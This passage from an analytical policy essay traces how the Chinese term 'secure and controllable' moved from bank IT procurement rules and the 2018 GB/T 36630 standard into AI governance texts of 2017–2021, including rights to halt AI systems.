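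Chen Li-ling found the legal case strong in parts but undecided, because so much depended on what made intellectual property "indigenous". The test might be whether Chinese citizens wrote the code, whether anyone wrote it in China, or whether the owner registered the rights there. China's defence also had a weakness. WTO rules on technical standards recognise national security as a legitimate aim, but Chinese law gives the CBRC a slightly different aim, which is to keep banks sound and maintain public confidence in them.

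The CBRC had already begun to make concessions. In a clarification on 12 February, it said that it was still studying how to handle source code and would act only after hearing different opinions. It also relaxed the intellectual property rule for software bundled with equipment, and said that banks did not necessarily have to consider a product's nationality when choosing secure and controllable technology. KPMG took this to mean that foreign firms could qualify if they shared core know-how and took part in joint development with Chinese partners.

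The English version says that suppliers could submit "certificates of origin" for bundled software, which wrongly suggests another question about nationality. The Chinese refers to proof that the software came from a lawful source (合法的来源证明), meaning that it was not pirated.

### Did "controllable" mean "not foreign"?

The case for equating the two starts with the policy's stated aims. KPMG's Chinese edition summarises Circular 39 as a medium- and long-term policy for bringing domestically made (国产) technology into banking. Morrison & Foerster likewise report that the circular stressed the development of local technology, and Chen and colleagues say that it was meant to promote strategic emerging industries. The ownership test for network equipment, the Chinese encryption standard and the question about makers' nationality on the forms also suggest a preference for domestic technology. King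 & Wood Mallesons, a firm with no obvious reason to offend the regulator, saw a preference for domestic vendors that the rules did not state openly.

The definition, however, did not exclude foreign products or guarantee that Chinese ones would qualify. None of the law firms mentions an exemption for domestic makers, so a Chinese software company that refused to file its source code would have failed the catalogue's conditions. Chen and colleagues describe IBM working with a local partner and releasing much of the design of its server chips. They also report the view within the industry that a foreign maker should count as controllable if it shared its intellectual property in a joint venture or ran an efficient research and service centre in China.

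The clarification of 12 February is limited evidence for the neutral reading. It came after the American protests, so it may show what the CBRC was willing to concede more than what it had originally meant. It also said only that banks need not consider nationality, which left them free to do so. A bank that had just reported its share of foreign equipment to the same regulator might well have thought it prudent to take nationality into account.

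The wording also suggests that "secure and controllable" did not in itself mean "not foreign". KPMG's Chinese edition lists among the policy's objectives that information technology should be "secure and controllable" and that important systems should be "independent and controllable" (自主可控). The opinions of 2003 had made the same distinction, which would have been pointless if the first phrase already ruled out foreign technology. However, the same briefing later uses "independent and controllable" for the catalogue's requirements in general, so even specialists explaining the rules to banks did not consistently distinguish the two phrases.

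Whether "controllable" meant Chinese therefore depended on the product. For a firewall or a router it came close to meaning that, because the software inside had to belong to a Chinese party or be licensed to one almost without limits. For a database, a foreign company could in principle qualify by filing its code and opening a research centre in China. These were demanding conditions, and Schaub thought that in practice "controllable" would come to mean localisation. That was a plausible forecast of what banks would end up buying, but "localisation" is a wrong translation of the word and obscures the regulator's complaint about closed systems, which would also have applied to a closed Chinese system.

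### The suspension and what became of the target

On 13 April 2015 the CBRC and the industry ministry told banks they were suspending Circular 317. Three days later Zhao Zeliang, a CAC official, explained the decision to foreign trade associations. According to *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended*, a notice from USITO, an American technology industry office in Beijing, Zhao said that parts of the guidelines were out of line with China's national principles and positions. He also said that the government still expected the CBRC to improve IT security in banks, so he did not mean that the policy was over.

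Foreign pressure clearly contributed to the suspension. Premier Li Keqiang told the US commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, about it in person on the day of the notice. But the notice cited opinions from financial institutions, and *China suspends invasive cyber security rules*, a Reuters report in iTnews, suggests that Chinese banks had also been important opponents. Their technology departments had been testing Chinese equipment since early 2014, mostly on non-critical work. The rules were supposed to give banks more control over their own technology, but they also restricted the banks' choice of equipment. Gene Cao, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, pointed out that if domestic equipment failed, the bank would be blamed and the CBRC might not be.

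According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the CBRC told the Financial Times that it was revising the guidelines and that promoting information security in banking was "completely necessary". Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington that September, the CBRC called in Cisco, IBM, Microsoft and other Western companies to discuss a new version. Finextra's *China revives controversial bank procurement rules*, citing Reuters, reported that vendors feared officials would discourage banks from buying foreign equipment regardless of the final wording. The fear had some basis, since Schaub had already observed that large foreign vendors appeared to have received significantly fewer orders from Chinese banks in 2014.

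Eighteen associations from Asia, Europe and North America answered the CBRC's request for comments on 14 September. Their submission, SIFMA's *Comments on CBRC Draft Regulations Affecting Technology Purchases* (2015), asked the regulator to judge the security of a bank's whole system and leave the choice of products to the bank. Along with a commercial argument, it made the security argument that an international bank running the same platform everywhere has fewer points for an attacker to try, and that special equipment for China would add more. The associations also explained that banks usually could not hand over a supplier's source code because their licences forbade it.

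It is unclear whether the CBRC ever issued the revised catalogue or measured banks against the 75 percent target in 2019. The target may have formally remained in force, since it was set in Circular 39 and USITO's account of the suspension mentions only Circular 317. Without the catalogue, however, banks and inspectors had no agreed way to decide which products counted towards the target. The dispute continued after the consultation. METI's *China*, a chapter in the Japanese trade ministry's review of other countries' trade measures, covers events up to December 2017 and still has an entry on the security regulation of IT equipment in Chinese banks.

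## The 2018 national standard for controllable products

In September 2018 the Chinese government published GB/T 36630, a five-part national standard that sets out a general method for judging how controllable a piece of information technology is. Banks and their inspectors had lacked such a method since the CBRC suspended its catalogue in 2015. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, oversaw the drafting, and the standard took effect on 1 April 2019.

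GB/T 36630 has the fullest known official definition of 安全可控 ("secure and controllable") for IT products. It defines the phrase by three rights that a user has against a supplier, whereas the earlier bank rules defined it by a bank's risks. The standard also explains how an evaluator can score a product on these rights.

### The laws behind the standard

The National Security Law, passed on 1 July 2015, put the term "secure and controllable" (安全可控) into statute. Article 25 gives the state the goal of making core network and information technology, critical infrastructure, and the information systems and data of important fields secure and controllable. The article does not define the term or place any duty on companies.

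Article 59 of the same law lets the state pursue that goal through national security reviews. Wu Danjun's *《网络安全审查办法》重磅解读* (2022), a commentary from the law firm Guantao, quotes the list of what officials may review, which has "foreign investment" and "network information technology products and services" as separate items. The legislators therefore chose to limit the investment item to foreign investment, but they did not limit the IT item to foreign products.

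The Cybersecurity Law of 7 November 2016 does not use the word 可控 ("controllable"). Its Article 16 tells the State Council and provincial governments to promote "secure and trustworthy" (安全可信) network products and services, again without defining the phrase. By then "secure and controllable" had a bad reputation among foreign companies. The US-China Business Council's *Technology Security and IT in China* (2016) treated it as an ambiguous label for the domestic products the government wanted people to buy. Chinese specialists had given the companies some reason for this view. In written testimony to a US congressional commission, Webster recalled that Chinese media had called a group of American firms the "eight guardian warriors" because of their deep presence in China's networks, and that security-minded analysts and officials contrasted them with "secure and controllable" systems. Although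 "trustworthy" may have sounded milder, it left officials at least as free to prefer Chinese products, because trust is harder to measure than control.

The law's enforceable requirements are more concrete. Under Article 22, suppliers may not install malicious programs. They must fix security flaws, tell users about them, and provide security maintenance for the period set by the rules or the contract. If a product collects users' information, the supplier must tell them and get their consent. A supplier that installs a malicious program or stops maintenance early, and then refuses to correct the problem or causes harm, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. These duties apply to both Chinese and foreign suppliers.

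The term "controllable" returned in May 2017, when the CAC issued trial measures for the security reviews that the law requires. Their stated purpose was to raise the "secure and controllable" level of network products and services, and reviewers were to focus on security (安全性) and controllability (可控性). The listed risks included illegal control or interruption of a product, supply chain weaknesses, and suppliers who illegally collect users' information or exploit users' dependence on them.

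The trial measures did not include a way to score any of this, but GB/T 36630 does. The introduction to its processor part, the Standardization Administration of China's *GB/T 36630.2-2018* (2018), cites the Cybersecurity Law and the trial measures as its basis. It also gives the rapid development of the processor industry as a purpose, so industrial policy was still a goal, although it came after national security and the needs of users.

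### Foreign objections and the standard's "recommended" status

TC260 had shown drafts to foreign companies before the trial measures existed. In December 2016 the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China commented on the drafts for processors, operating systems and office software. Its *Submission of Comments to TC260 on Secure & Controllable Standards* (2016) asked TC260 to remove requirements to disclose source code and to keep data in China, and to clarify the rules on encryption. It also asked whether a "recommended" standard would in practice become compulsory for state-owned companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

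Two principles in the published general part partly address such complaints. Evaluators must score similar products by the same rules and without discrimination, and they must not infringe the supplier's intellectual property during the evaluation. But the published indicators for operating systems include how transparent the product's design is and whether someone can reproduce the product. An evaluator could hardly check either without seeing a lot of source code, so the final text may have only softened the demand for code.

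A supplier that ignores the 2018 standard breaks no law, but an operator of critical infrastructure can be penalized for using the wrong product. Under Article 65 of the Cybersecurity Law, an operator using a product that has failed a required security review, or never went through one, must stop using it and pay a fine of one to ten times the purchase price. A cautious purchasing manager would therefore want evidence that a product is controllable, and a good score under a national standard is the obvious evidence to ask for. The government later issued lists of approved products, which made the choice simpler still.

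### The user's three rights

The general part, the Standardization Administration of China's *GB/T 36630.1-2018* (2018), describes controllability as the basis on which a user can trust a product. Each of the three rights covers both what the user can do and what the supplier is prohibited from doing.

Control of data means that users decide what happens to their own data, and the supplier may not obtain it in any form without authorization. A printer that secretly sent copies of documents to its maker would violate this right, as would a cloud company that read its customers' files. The drafters saw this risk at every stage, from the collection of data to its destruction.

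Control of the product means that users can operate what they own without interference. The supplier may not control or manipulate it over the network without authorization. It may therefore make remote repairs that the customer has agreed to, but may not keep a hidden account that lets it switch off a server. Much of the risk arises before the sale, because a supplier can build in such access during research or production.

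Choice of product means users can decide for themselves what to use. The supplier may not exploit their dependence to gain an improper advantage or to damage their rights. The standard's examples of such conduct are withholding reasonable security support, forcing users to update, and maliciously interrupting supply. Chinese users had already experienced a loss of support in April 2014, when Microsoft stopped supporting Windows XP while a great many computers in China still ran it.

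The word "maliciously" leaves a gap because it is hard to apply to an embargo. An American chipmaker that stops deliveries because the US government orders it to is obeying the law and may regret the lost sales. Yet an embargo is the danger Chinese officials have most reason to fear. The scoring rules partly close the gap because they count the stability of supply regardless of who would be to blame for an interruption.

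The same three concerns appear in the binding texts issued before and after the standard, but only the standard turns them into user rights.

| Right of the user | Conduct the 2018 standard forbids | Supplier's duty under the 2016 Cybersecurity Law | Supplier's pledge under the 2022 review measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of data | Obtaining the user's data without authorization | Tell users and get consent before collecting their information | Not to obtain user data illegally |
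| Control of the product | Controlling or manipulating it over the network without authorization | Install no malicious programs | Not to control or manipulate users' equipment illegally |
| Choice of product | Exploiting dependence, for example through forced updates or a malicious halt in supply | Keep up security maintenance for the set period | Not to interrupt supply or necessary support without a legitimate reason |

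None of these texts protects the user from the Chinese state. Article 28 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give the police and state security agencies technical support in their lawful work. A company can therefore fully control its data, as the standard defines control, and still have to hand it over to the police.

### How an evaluator scores a product

An evaluation begins when a user applies for one, which fits a standard about the customer's rights. The evaluator tells the supplier which samples, documents and other evidence to provide, checks them, and assembles a team, with outside experts if necessary. The team then plans its method, carries out the evaluation on site and analyses the results.

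One of the two kinds of indicators, the priority item, covers defects so serious that a single one reduces the whole score to zero. The evaluator checks priority items first and stops if the product fails. Whether a type of product has priority items depends on its technical characteristics. Processors have one, and operating systems have none.

Products that get past this stage receive a score on general items, which follow the product's life from the laboratory to the customer's premises.

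- Research and production. For operating systems, the Standardization Administration of China's *GB/T 36630.3-2018* (2018) lists the transparency of design and implementation, reproducibility, the supplier's ability to develop the key technology itself, and how well the product fits into the wider ecosystem.
- Supply chain. The evaluator judges whether the supplier can keep delivering, which includes whether it has a stable core team. The evaluator then turns to the supplier's own suppliers, to see whether the core components are controllable, whether each link in the chain is traceable, and whether the chain is stable.
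- Maintenance. This covers how promptly and properly the supplier provides service, how long it can go on doing so, and how it handles users' data.

The result is a degree of controllability, where the ownership condition of 2007 had allowed only a pass or a fail.

Separate parts for processors, operating systems, office suites and general-purpose computers follow the general part. The last of these, the Standardization Administration of China's *GB/T 36630.5-2018* (2018), covers servers and personal computers but not phones or tablets. Its definition of a server includes machines with x86, Power and ARM processors, all designs of foreign origin, so the drafters evidently expected evaluators to assess such machines rather than reject them outright. The standard has no separate part for databases or routers, which had been central to the dispute over the bank rules. All five parts are still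 in force, according to the Chinese library record for GB/T 36630.5-2018.

### A processor under evaluation

Suppose a Chinese company designs a server processor around a core licensed from a foreign firm, and a factory in Taiwan makes the chip. An electricity company wants to buy servers that contain the chip and applies for an evaluation.

The evaluator first looks at intellectual property, the priority item for processors. The chip company must own the relevant rights or be entitled to use them, so a valid licence is enough. If a court has found that the chip infringes a patent and the company has not resolved the infringement, the score is zero. The rule makes sense as protection for the customer, since an infringing chip may disappear from the market and lose its technical support. It also protects patent holders, many of whom are foreign.

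This test is much easier for a foreign product to pass than Article 21 of the 2007 measures, which required the core technology of a firewall to have its own Chinese intellectual property. However, the supplier must own or use its rights in accordance with national laws "and policy requirements", so a future policy could be stricter about foreign licences.

The evaluator next examines research and production, which for a processor includes design, tape-out (sending the finished design to a factory for a first batch), packaging and testing. The company would probably lose points here for the licensed core, because its engineers may be able to connect the core to the rest of the chip but unable to explain or change what is inside it.

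The factory in Taiwan is a problem under the supply-chain items because an American export rule could stop it from accepting the company's orders, as happened to Huawei's chip-design business in 2020. The evaluator would want to know whether another factory could make the same chip. Under maintenance, the company has to show that it can correct flaws promptly for as long as the electricity company uses its servers. Data handling matters less here than it would for a cloud service, because a processor does not normally send data to its maker.

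An Intel processor would go through the same steps. Intel owns most of its designs, so it should have little trouble with the priority item, and it could point to more research than any Chinese rival. It would be weaker on continuity of supply, because it has to obey American export controls, and on transparency if it refused to show its designs. Most American chip companies would have the same weaknesses, so the scores could favour Chinese products even though no rule openly deducts points for nationality.

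The choice of drafters is another reason for suspicion. Drafters of the processor part included the Chinese chip designers Loongson, Zhaoxin and Phytium, and drafters of the computer part included Huawei, Lenovo and Inspur. These companies had an interest in a test that their own products would pass. However, two other drafters of the processor part relied on American technology. Chengdu Haiguang designed chips under licence from AMD, and Guizhou Huaxintong was a joint venture with Qualcomm. These two would have had no reason to support a definition that ruled out foreign designs, which may be partly why the standard treats lawful use of someone else's rights as sufficient.

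### Products that disobey when the supplier behaves well

Controllability in GB/T 36630 is a relation between a supplier and a user, and the product matters mainly because the supplier could use it to harm the user. Every prohibition in the definition concerns something a supplier does, and the scoring items measure how far a user can rely on the supplier and the companies behind it.

Although the phrase "secure and controllable" begins with 安全 ("secure"), the drafters also kept controllability separate from how well a product protects its user. The parts on processors, operating systems and computers all exclude the product's security functions and performance, which other standards cover, and the processor part describes being "secure and controllable" as only one attribute of a processor. A chip with weak encryption could therefore score well if its maker was open about the design and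 could guarantee supply.

Two passages in the general part, however, could also cover unintended failures. The text on the right to control a product begins with the words that the user "can control its products independently", which, taken alone, would cover a machine that did not respond to its owner's commands for any reason. The standard also requires a product's implementation to match the functions its supplier claims. If the manual describes a stop command that does not work, the product does not meet this requirement, even if the cause is an honest mistake.

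These passages do not make the standard a test of whether a product obeys its user. The requirement about claimed functions is meant to control risks to the user's rights, and the definition of those rights describes the risks as acts of the supplier. The requirement is well suited to finding a hidden function that the supplier has not declared. It is much less useful for a product whose behaviour the supplier cannot fully describe in advance, such as an AI model that learns from data. An honest developer might publish everything it knows about such a model, promise ten years of support and keep no access to it, and the model might still act against its user's instructions. The user would then have no complaint under the three rights, because the supplier would have done nothing wrong.

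The standard shows that an official text could define 安全可控 at length, with indicators and a scoring method, entirely in the supply-chain sense. It does not show that Chinese officials were indifferent to the risk of systems pursuing aims of their own. It covers processors, operating systems, office suites and computers, and its drafters had little reason to consider that risk in such products.

### From controllability to supply-chain security

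On 13 April 2020, the CAC and eleven other agencies replaced the 2017 trial measures with the Cybersecurity Review Measures. The stated purpose of reviews changed from raising the "secure and controllable" level of products to securing the supply chain for critical information infrastructure, meaning systems in fields such as energy, transport and finance whose failure could seriously harm the country.

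The agencies revised the measures again after the CAC opened reviews of the ride-hailing company Didi and other internet companies in July 2021. The current Cybersecurity Review Measures are dated 28 December 2021 and took effect on 15 February 2022. The revision kept supply-chain security as the first aim and added data security. Internet platforms that hold the personal information of more than a million users must now apply for a review before listing shares abroad.

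The 2022 measures do not use the word 可控, but they turn the three rights in the 2018 definition into contractual promises. When an operator of critical infrastructure applies for a review, it must have its supplier promise not to obtain user data illegally, not to control or manipulate users' equipment illegally, and not to interrupt supply or necessary technical support without a legitimate reason. The policy therefore continued after 2020 without the phrase "secure and controllable", and its content became more binding.

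The pledge on supply raises the same difficulty as the word "maliciously" in the standard, since an American company would regard an export ban as a legitimate reason to stop deliveries. Reviewers do not have to settle that point, because the measures also require them to weigh risks, including the damage that a break in supply would do to an operator's business and the chance that "political, diplomatic, trade" or other factors will cause one. They also consider how open and transparent a product is, how diverse its sources are, how reliable its supply channels are, and whether its supplier obeys Chinese law.

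A supplier's nationality is not on the list, but it affects the risk of a political embargo, and on that criterion a review comes closer to treating foreignness as a defect than anything in GB/T 36630 does. The criterion about diverse sources has the opposite effect, because an operator that bought everything from one Chinese company would do badly on it.

The official deadlines are fairly short. The review office has 10 working days to decide whether a case needs a review and 30 more to reach a preliminary conclusion, which can be extended by 15. It then has another 15 to hear from the other agencies. Wu puts the normal maximum at 70 working days. If the agencies disagree, the case goes to a special procedure that generally takes up to 90 more working days but can take longer. Agencies can also propose a review of a product that nobody has submitted, with the approval of the party's central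 commission for cybersecurity.

The October 2025 amendments to the Cybersecurity Law left this arrangement largely unchanged. In the Japanese translation by the trade agency JETRO, *中華人民共和国サイバーセキュリティ法* (2026), the provision on "secure and trustworthy" products has moved to Article 17 and the security review to Article 37. The fine is still one to ten times the purchase price, but officials can now also order an offender to remove the effects on national security, which could cost more than the fine if the operator has built a data centre around the wrong equipment.

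### The Micron decision of 2023

On 31 March 2023 the CAC announced a review of the products that Micron, an American maker of memory chips, was selling in China. On 21 May, well within the normal time limit, it announced that the products had failed. It said they had relatively serious cybersecurity problems, which created a major risk for the supply chain of critical information infrastructure and affected national security. It told operators of that infrastructure to stop buying them.

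The announcement did not describe the problems, so outsiders cannot check the finding. Data control and product control are the hardest of the user's three rights to connect with a memory chip, which stores what the processor sends it and does not usually communicate with its maker, though it could still contain a flaw or a hidden function. Dependence is the more natural worry, because Micron had to follow American export controls, which Washington had sharply tightened for chip technology going to China in October 2022. But the CAC referred to security problems in the products and did not claim that Micron was likely to stop supplying them.

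The timing also fits retaliation for the American controls. Micron was a convenient target because customers could buy similar memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix or from newer Chinese producers. Retaliation is compatible with concern about American suppliers, since either motive would lead officials to start with a product that China could do without.

The CAC's decision excluded one American company from one group of customers and left the South Korean firms free to sell to them. This fits better with a concern about suppliers that answer to a hostile government than with a concern about foreign suppliers in general, so it is poor evidence that "controllable" had come to mean "Chinese". The decision still reduced the operators' choice of products, which GB/T 36630 protects against interference by suppliers but which the regulator restricted here.

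## The phrase enters AI policy, 2017–2021

The State Council first said that AI must be "controllable" in its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, dated 8 July 2017. This was two months after the CAC issued its trial measures for reviewing network products, and more than a year before the standard for controllable processors and operating systems came out. The plan aims to make China one of the world's main centres of AI innovation by 2030. It was more the science ministry's project than the cybersecurity regulators'. In Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), Wang Zhigang, a vice minister of science and technology, explains the plan, and the office that carried it out was in the same ministry.

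### Three uses in the 2017 plan

The word 可控 ("controllable") appears three times in the State Council's plan, first in an opening survey of the situation. The survey describes AI as a field of international competition, an engine of growth and a help to government, then turns to its uncertainties. It lists the expected effects of AI as changes to the structure of employment, strain on the law and social ethics, invasion of privacy and challenges to the norms of international relations. It therefore calls for enough prevention and guidance to ensure AI's 安全、可靠、可控发展, "secure, reliable and controllable development". This three-part formula predates its best-known early appearance, Xi's speech of October 2018, by fifteen months.

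The second use is in an outline of how research, applications and industry should advance together. China should lead in theory, hold the high ground in technology, and be "secure and controllable in application" (应用上安全可控). The third is in a passage on safety supervision, where officials are told to watch AI's effects on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term, and to keep its development "within a secure and controllable range" (规制在安全可控范围内).

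| Phrase | What should be controllable | Concerns in the same passage | Closest sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 安全、可靠、可控发展 | The development of AI | Jobs, law and ethics, privacy, international norms | System sense, loosely |
| 应用上安全可控 | The application of AI | Scientific and technological leadership | Unclear |
| 规制在安全可控范围内 | The development of AI | Jobs, social ethics, national security, state secrets | System sense, loosely |

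The system sense fits only loosely, because the first and third passages are about a whole technology and its effects on society, and the controller is presumably the state. A government could satisfy them with retraining schemes and a privacy law even if nobody could stop a particular robot. But the danger comes from AI and its uses, whoever makes it, so the phrase cannot be only about suppliers.

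The second use is harder to classify. A power company that runs its grid with a foreign firm's model might well fail to be "secure and controllable in application" in the supply-chain sense. However, the preceding clause already covers the demand for technological strength, so "controllable" would add little if it only meant Chinese-made.

The plan treats dependence on foreign technology as a problem but never uses the term 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"). It acknowledges that China lags developed countries in core algorithms, high-end chips and software. In the plan, 自主 mostly describes machines that act by themselves, although the plan also calls for a technology platform for self-driving vehicles that is 我国自主的 ("our country's own"). It invites foreign AI companies to open research centres in China, which suggests that controllable AI did not have to exclude foreign involvement.

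The passage closest to a fear of losing control over machines lists 机器人异化, "the alienation of robots", among the problems that all countries share and should study together. It does not contain 可控. In Marxist writing, alienation occurs when something people have made gains power over them. The drafters do not elaborate, so the phrase shows only that the idea had reached a State Council document by 2017. None of the three uses of 可控 has the content sense, which concerns what an AI system writes or depicts.

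### The Politburo session of October 2018

Xi led a Politburo study session on AI on 31 October 2018. The lecturer was Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University who sat on the advisory committee for the 2017 plan. Xinhua's summary, as translated by New America, has a long passage on innovation near the start, where Xi says he wants core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands" (牢牢掌握在自己手里). Passages on the economy and public services follow. Xi turns to risk only near the end, after calling for more AI in city management and public security. He says officials should analyse and prevent potential dangers, protect the people's interests and national security, and ensure that AI is 安全、可靠、可控 (safe or secure, reliable, and controllable). The next sentence is about research on legal, ethical and social issues.

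The separation may well be deliberate. The innovation passage repeats the first two aims of the 2017 outline, leading in theory and holding the technological high ground, but omits the third, "secure and controllable in application", and moves on to the demand for technology in Chinese hands. The word "controllable" appears only in the passage on risk.

Xi's speechwriters also had a standard term for technological independence, 自主可控. A Chinese Academy of Sciences compilation of Xi's remarks on science and technology includes his call for core technologies to be 自主可控 in a speech to China's two national academies on 28 May 2018. He repeated the call on 22 October at Gree, a home appliance maker, nine days before the AI session. The term does not appear in Xinhua's summary of that session or in the compilation's extracts from it.

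Those extracts include a fuller version of the risk passage. Xi calls AI a "double-edged sword", lists the 2017 plan's worries in nearly the same words, and cites the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark that powerful AI could be the best or the worst thing to happen to humanity. In the next sentence, Xi asks officials to prepare in advance and ensure that AI is secure, reliable and controllable. This context makes it very unlikely that the request was a warning about American chips.

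The placement is therefore good evidence that Xi used the phrase to discuss what AI might do to people, and treated dependence on foreign technology as a separate matter. His earlier letter to an AI conference in Shanghai, dated 17 September 2018, fits this reading. He lists law, security, employment and ethics as problems on which countries need to cooperate, and offers to work with them to protect security.

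We can learn much less from the placement about what "controllable" requires. In the compilation's extracts, Xi calls for a system to supervise and evaluate AI safety and for a monitoring and early-warning mechanism. These would help the state watch over the technology, but he does not say there what an operator must be able to do with a particular system, such as switch it off. Most of the listed worries, such as lost jobs and invaded privacy, can come from systems that do what their owners want, and Hawking, as quoted, does not explain how AI might turn out to be the worst thing.

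The placement does not exclude suppliers altogether either, because the sentence in Xinhua's summary mentions national security. In a speech on major risks on 21 January 2019, Xi described security in science and technology as part of national security. In the same passage, he called for faster work on China's technological weak points and for new laws on AI, gene editing, self-driving vehicles and drones. His use of "national security" could therefore cover a shortage of chips as well as a dangerous drone.

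The content sense of control had its own vocabulary. Four days after the speech on risks, at a Politburo session on the media, Xi called for mainstream values to "steer" algorithms (用主流价值导向驾驭“算法”) in order to guide public opinion better. The passage does not use 可控 ("controllable").

The Politburo did not study AI again until 2025, when Xi repeated the phrase, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Until then, officials and scholars who wanted to know what "controllable" required of an AI system had to look to bodies below the Politburo.

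### The governance principles of 2019

The office in charge of the 2017 plan set up an expert committee on AI governance in February 2019. The committee was to handle legal and ethical issues, Liu reported for the state broadcaster CGTN in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (2019). Its members were experts on AI and public policy from universities and research institutions, according to China Daily's *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (2019). The committee published eight principles on 17 June, after inviting suggestions online and consulting various parties.

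The fifth principle is headed 安全可控 ("secure and controllable"), the phrase used in the bank rules. Under it, the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee asks that AI systems keep improving their transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability (透明性、可解释性、可靠性、可控性). "Controllable" now describes AI systems, whereas the 2017 plan applied it to the development and use of AI in general.

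The explanation is circular, since it lists controllability as one ingredient of being "secure and controllable". Transparency does little to clarify what the phrase means for AI, because the 2018 standard for operating systems also includes it, as a protection against a supplier with something to hide. Explainability is more informative because it addresses a problem that can arise even when an AI developer is honest. The developer may still be unable to explain why a model rejected a loan application. The principle sets no condition on who owns the technology or whether the supplier can keep delivering it.

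The eighth principle in the text by the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee calls for continued research into the risks of ["increasingly advanced AI"], in the English translation, so that AI always moves in a direction that benefits society. The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, published on 25 May 2019, contain a very similar passage but name artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. Their lead drafter, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also sat on the national committee. The similarity suggests that the national text drew on the Beijing principles or on the same discussions, though its drafters seem to have preferred less speculative wording.

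### The ethical norms of 2021

On 25 September 2021 the same committee issued ethical norms, which it presented as a more detailed way to put the 2019 principles into practice. Its chair, the Tsinghua University policy scholar Xue Lan, said in an interview about the norms that if people ignored the small problems of a new technology, these could build up until the whole of society opposed it. Xue wanted to give companies clear rules before that happened.

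Article 3 of the norms does explain controllability as a matter of people's rights over AI. Under the heading 确保可控可信 ("ensure controllability and trustworthiness"), the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee lists three:

- people may choose whether to accept a service that AI provides (有权选择是否接受);
- they may leave an interaction with AI at any time (有权随时退出);
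- they may halt the operation of an AI system at any time (有权随时中止).

The stated purpose is to keep AI "under human control" (处于人类控制之下) at all times. The article also gives humans full "autonomous" (自主) decision-making power, so 自主 here describes people rather than a country or a machine.

This is an early official definition of 可控 in the system sense, and the clearest in the four texts. An industry alliance had put a similar idea into a draft pledge in 2019, but this definition came from a committee that the government had set up. It is imprecise, though, because the heading joins "controllable" to "trustworthy" and it is unclear which rights belong to which word.

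The phrase "human control" also leaves unclear who may halt a system. A customer can refuse to talk to a bank's chatbot, but no bank would let one customer shut it down for everybody, so in practice the third right must belong to the operator or the authorities. Under Article 17, suppliers should be ready to help "relevant" parties intervene in a system in accordance with the law, which supports this reading.

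The Chinese verb in the third right is weaker than the usual translation. CSET translates it as "terminate", but 中止 ordinarily means to suspend or break off, and a different word, 终止, means to terminate. The 2024 Tsinghua glossary lists both verbs under controllability. On a strict reading, the norms require that a system can be paused, which would be enough to stop a robot arm from injuring someone but would not oblige anyone to withdraw the system permanently.

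The first two rights protect people from companies as much as from machines. Article 16 also requires suppliers to offer users a simple way to opt in or out of AI. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time* linked the norms to Beijing's campaign, then at its height, to rein in large technology companies. The supplier is thus a possible threat under the norms, as in the 2018 standard, which gives users rights over their data, equipment and choice of product.

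But the 2018 standard is meant mainly for customers who depend on a product and fear that the supplier will withdraw it or misuse its access, while the 2021 norms are for people who want to stop using an AI service and fear that it will continue.

Suppose a hospital in Chengdu uses a Chinese diagnostic model that runs on American chips. The hospital can meet the controllability clause of the norms if patients can ask for a human doctor instead, at the start or partway through, and staff can stop the model when it gives strange results. An evaluator applying the 2018 standard to the hospital's servers would instead ask whether an embargo could cut off the supply of chips. The hospital could easily do well under the norms and badly under the standard.

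Article 12 repeats the 2019 list of qualities, including 可控性 ("controllability"), and calls on developers to build them into algorithms from the design stage. It also calls for systems to gradually become verifiable and predictable. Predictability matters more for AI than for a router because an operator who cannot foresee what a model will do may not know when to halt it.

### Where the formula came from

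No public drafting record explains why any of the four texts uses the word "controllable" (可控). Chinese officials may have carried the phrase over from information security, or they may have chosen the word when they took up ideas from international debates on AI ethics.

The wording favours the first account. By 2017 "secure and controllable" had been in official texts on information security for fourteen years, so the plan's drafters would have known it even if they had never worked on an IT standard. The plan's third use of 可控 also appears alongside other information security language, including references to state secrets, monitoring and early warning, and a protection system that covers people, technology, equipment and management.

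However, 安全 and 可控 are ordinary words. Chinese officials often say that a risk is "controllable" or that a situation is "within a controllable range", whether they are discussing bad loans or a flood. The plan's third use, about keeping development within such a range, reads much like this usage and may not come from rules about servers.

The worries expressed around the phrase support the second account. Chinese specialists explicitly placed AI risk in an international history. An AI security white paper from a leading Chinese think tank, which New America translated in February 2019, traces concern about AI risk from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics in 1942 to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk in 2017. Hawking and Musk both endorsed the Asilomar principles, which AI researchers drew up in California in January 2017. Under one of these principles, "Human Control", people should choose whether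 to delegate decisions to AI. The first right listed in the Chinese norms of 2021 is similar.

The European Union's expert group published its guidelines for trustworthy AI in April 2019, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in May. Both could have influenced the committee's principles that June, which address many of the same topics. But the State Council had already published the formula in 2017, so it could not have come from either document. The Asilomar principles are early enough to have been a source, but they do not contain the three adjectives as a set.

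The institutional evidence counts against a direct transfer of the phrase from the people who wrote IT security rules. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that the science ministry led AI policy from 2017 to early 2020 and that the CAC had only a marginal role. The members of the 2019 committee came from universities and research institutes, whereas chip and computer companies helped draft the parts of the 2018 standard on processors and computers. There is no sign that the committee as a body had worked on that standard, though individual members may have.

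Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo on AI, had long led the working group for AVS, a family of Chinese video-coding standards developed partly to avoid royalties on foreign patents. He therefore knew a good deal about IT standards and technological independence. But AVS deals with video compression rather than the security of systems such as bank servers, and a lecturer at a study session does not necessarily write Xi's remarks.

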